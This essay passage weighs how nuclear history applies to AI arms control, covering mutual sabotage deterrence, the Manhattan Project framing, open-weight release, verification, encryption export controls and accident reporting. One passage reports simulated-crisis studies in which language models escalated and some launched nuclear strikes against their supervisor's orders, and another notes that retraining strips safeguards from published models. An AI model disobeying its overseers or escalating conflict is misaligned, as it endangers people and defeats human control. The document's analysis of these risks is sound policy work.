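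Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in 2025 from mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In the AI version, no state makes a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that nobody could miss, but the sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, so it depends on noticing a possibly secret project in time. The comparison is useful for showing this important difference, but dangerous if it leads people to assume that the AI version would be as stable as the original.

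Warnings often depend on differences between the nuclear and AI cases. One of the works Hatz reviewed contrasts the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the NPT. The superpowers agreed on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The United States and China have no comparable understanding of what would make AI competition stable, and this is a reason to expect less from a grand bargain now.

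The history of radical proposals for nuclear control also makes similar ideas for AI easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered plans that would normally have seemed naive, including international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. Using the history this way requires very little similarity between AI and nuclear technology, but the Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows that officials can consider giving up national control, not that they will.

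Hatz's review included only works that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations, so someone who thought the nuclear comparison useless would be less likely to appear among the 43. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but it doesn't test whether their advice is good.

### Does the comparison waste effort?

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the nuclear comparison makes people overestimate how well governments can control the spread of AI models. They also think it emphasizes weapons too much and prosperity too little, and that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time from more practical efforts.

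Much of this is compatible with Hatz's review. Horowitz and Kahn object to copying nuclear institutions, and most of the works Hatz reviewed that discuss the IAEA as a model also stress its limits. The main disagreement is over whether people can borrow nuclear concepts without also borrowing the expectations attached to them.

Specialists seem able to use the nuclear comparison without being misled by it. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The participants doubted that anyone could build a complete AI counterpart to the nonproliferation regime, and thought small agreements, voluntary commitments and regular expert talks were more plausible places to start. American and Chinese diplomats have also set up a dialogue and an incident channel, but no inspectorate. Horowitz and Kahn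 give no example of practical work that suffered because of the idea of an "IAEA for AI", so their claim that it wastes effort is plausible but unproven.

The comparison may do more harm when people use it to argue for a race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on nuclear winter warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. A government that expects total victory or total defeat will see little point in a modest agreement.

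### The Manhattan Project as a model

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Three months later the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) says analysts have examined three parts of the nuclear comparison too little: this framing, command and control, and safety. She thinks the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme would leave it with less of both.

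The Manhattan Project and frontier AI are both urgent, expensive and important to national security. But the usual lesson from the Manhattan Project, that a government should gather the best people in secret and build the technology first, depends on the government being in charge, and it isn't in charge of AI development. Participants at the February meeting pointed out that the US government is not the main builder of frontier AI systems, so it can't manage them through centralised secrecy or direct control. According to their report, the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion, while current investment in AI data centres is above $400 billion.

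Private investment also makes AI harder to stop. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) reports a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a massive stock market crash. Stopping the AI boom might cause one, so negotiators would face opposition from investors as well as from generals and rival governments. That is a good reason to prefer measures that let business continue, such as declarations.

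Tooze also thinks that historical comparisons tend to comfort people because they already know how events turned out. The world survived its only nuclear arms race, but nobody knows how much of that was due to good policy and how much to luck. The superpowers' management of that race is therefore weak evidence that somebody will manage this one.

Chessen and Martell (2025) consider the Manhattan Project too narrow a model and suggest the Apollo programme, which they describe as an effort by the whole of society. Apollo fits AI's breadth better, but the United States could land on the Moon and declare that it had won. AI has no obvious equivalent to that landing. Using either model also means assuming that the race is worth running, which an arms control negotiator needs to question.

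Despite the differences, the Manhattan Project still shows that fear of a rival depends on what each side can see of the other, whoever employs the scientists. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but the German programme never came close. Panda and McKeon similarly say that one benefit of good verification is avoiding worst-case thinking.

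### Public release and the people who decide on it

In a Foreign Affairs essay that Gibbons quotes, Panda and Christopher David LaRoche argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. The closest nuclear parallel is probably the Atoms for Peace programme, but the United States chose who took part, and each country had to build or receive a reactor and keep it fuelled. People who download an open-weight model need nothing more from its developer. They can also retrain it, which Klyman and Piliero note is an easy and cheap way to remove its safeguards.

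Publicly releasing a model's weights undermines any lesson from nuclear arms control that assumes the supplier keeps some control. Two examples are the NPT's exchange of peaceful technology for inspections and permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero say that the United States shared this lock technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI that rivals would be glad to have. Such a lock could work on a model that stays in its developer's data centre, but it would be much less reliable on published weights, because anyone who has them can try to remove the lock by training the model further.

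The podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is both more urgent and harder than building international frameworks. One practical reason to agree is that a government that can't stop its own companies from publishing a dangerous model can't credibly promise another government that they won't. But domestic rules don't protect a country from models released by foreign companies, so governments should work on both at the same time.

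Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Releasing a model doesn't itself kill anyone, but other people might later use it to harm millions. She thinks the comparison helps here because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to agree.

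Requiring a second approval passes the test easily. The main argument for letting a president decide alone is that an incoming attack might leave only minutes to respond. A company can usually delay a release by a week, so waiting for a second approval would do much less harm. It would also achieve less, because the United States has one president but several leading AI companies, and a second approval at one company doesn't restrain the others unless the law requires it of all of them.

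The nuclear comparison is partly useful for safety. Modern nuclear regulation makes the operator prove that a plant is safe enough, and AI developers could bear the same burden of proof. The methods of proof are harder to transfer. Participants at the February meeting described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a general safety test may reveal little about how well a model will do a particular job.

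Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, but no instrument can yet show experts from both sides that an AI system won't do something harmful (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). A treaty that banned "unsafe" models would therefore give inspectors nothing to measure. They would have something to measure if the treaty covered chips instead.

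### Private developers, unproven harm and systems that act

The three questions about harm, inputs and impact leave out some differences that matter a great deal in negotiations, including that private companies build most AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. A treaty binds governments, so each government would have to make its companies comply.

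That is difficult but not new. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants, and the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar responsibility for AI, which would give governments a reason to supervise developers more closely. The companies may not always cooperate. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were openly disputing safeguards on military use. Companies that set their own limits on how their technology is used can also restrain a government, which the designers of the atomic bomb could not do.

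No event has also demonstrated AI's worst dangers the way Hiroshima demonstrated the bomb's. A single American bomber destroyed the city in August 1945, whereas the firebombing of Tokyo that March, which killed over 100,000 people, took more than 300. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the nonproliferation regime partly to the worldwide consensus that followed. Panda suspects that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", because it will improve step by step while armies and businesses gradually adopt it.

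The lack of such a moment makes agreement harder but not impossible. States banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. A catastrophe also does not guarantee a treaty. The Baruch Plan failed even though the world had just seen what an atomic bomb could do, and the NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima. A demonstration mainly settles whether the danger is real. Governments still disagree about that for AI, so they also disagree about what they would lose by accepting a limit.

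The difference from nuclear weapons with the least precedent is that AI systems may act on their own. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played the leaders of countries in simulated crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are now old, and a simulated crisis can't show how often models would behave this way in a real one. Still, nuclear weapons have no capacity to disobey orders. Even Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system that could enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership, only followed rules set by its designers.

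Earlier calculations about cheating treated a violation as a government's choice, which a penalty can deter. Accidents are different. Suppose a country has 1,000 military AI systems, and each has one chance in a thousand per year of doing something serious that nobody authorised. The chance of at least one such act in a year is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

Penalizing a government for an accident might lead it to build safer systems, but it might also lead the government to hide the accident. An AI agreement therefore needs separate rules for accidents, with lighter treatment for governments that report them promptly.

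### Encryption and the control of software

Other technologies fit some of AI's properties better than nuclear weapons do.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Electricity | Civil aviation | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm concentrated? | No | No | Mostly in crashes | Partly, in frontier models |
| Can anyone withhold the inputs? | No | Rarely | Partly, since few firms make airliners | For a time, through chips |
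| Strategic impact | A step for each cipher, which is either readable or not | Graded | Graded | Graded, with a possible step later |
| Can each side check? | No | Little need | Yes | Partly |

Encryption is the best guide to what happens when a government tries to control software. Until 1996 the United States classified most encryption programs as munitions, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In practice, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The 128-bit keys available in the United States had about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many.

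Strong encryption spread anyway. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case without charges. The rules didn't cover printed books, so his supporters published the source code as a book that people abroad could buy and scan. Foreign companies also wrote encryption software.

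The 40-bit limit also became outdated. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using spare computers, and by early 1997 a graduate student in California needed less than four hours. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, online shops needed strong encryption to protect payments, and some judges ruled that source code was protected speech. In January 2000 the Clinton administration removed most of the restrictions on commercial products.

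This history closely matches the case of open-weight models. People in other countries can download a published file for free, a fixed technical limit soon becomes obsolete, and the controlling country's own companies lobby against the rules. The American decision to drop export controls on model weights and concentrate on hardware is consistent with this history.

The comparison with encryption is misleading for unpublished models. One person could write PGP and anyone could run it on a home computer, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Governments therefore have a chance to act before release that they never had with encryption. Encryption is also mainly a defensive tool, so its spread made most people safer, but a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well.

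The encryption rules partly succeeded. They kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years, as the intelligence agencies wanted. But some web software continued to support the weak export versions long afterwards, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them. A government that required companies to sell weaker AI abroad might similarly leave foreign hospitals and banks with worse defences for years.

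### Electricity, aviation and ships at sea

AI resembles electricity in its breadth of use and gradual adoption. No treaty limits electricity, even though enriching uranium takes a lot of it. Governments instead regulate wiring, appliances and power stations, and a similar approach is sensible for AI in shops, schools and offices.

The comparison with electricity is a poor guide to the most capable AI models, where the danger is most concentrated. Unlike a power station, such a model could copy itself, break into a foreign bank or help design a better model. The newest model may also be one of a handful that can carry out the hardest cyberattacks, while the newest generator gives its owner no special ability to attack anyone.

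Civil aviation shows how competitors can share safety standards, and its investigators study accidents so that other airlines can avoid similar ones. Hatz found that researchers already use aviation as a model for reporting AI accidents and near misses. Aviation's approach would suit the separate accident rules that an AI agreement needs, since pilots and airlines report more when they don't expect punishment for an honest mistake.

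But a plane crash is hard to hide and leaves wreckage to examine, while an AI failure may go unnoticed or look like a human error. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, so a certificate that takes years to obtain is still worth having, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months. A country can also keep an unsafe airliner out of its airspace much more easily than it can keep out a file containing an AI model.

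For military rivals, rules about ships may be a more useful model than rules about airliners. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous behaviour, such as operating too close to each other's ships, rather than the ships themselves. They think this made the agreement more durable as technology changed. The agreement also required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and they suggest similar notice of AI incidents or the start of large training runs. However, a captain can see which navy's ship is coming too close, while the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who is responsible or whether anyone ordered it.

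Klyman and Piliero also cite Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's 2015 promise not to use hacking to steal commercial secrets. Neither country had to give up any hacking tools. Within about three years, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.
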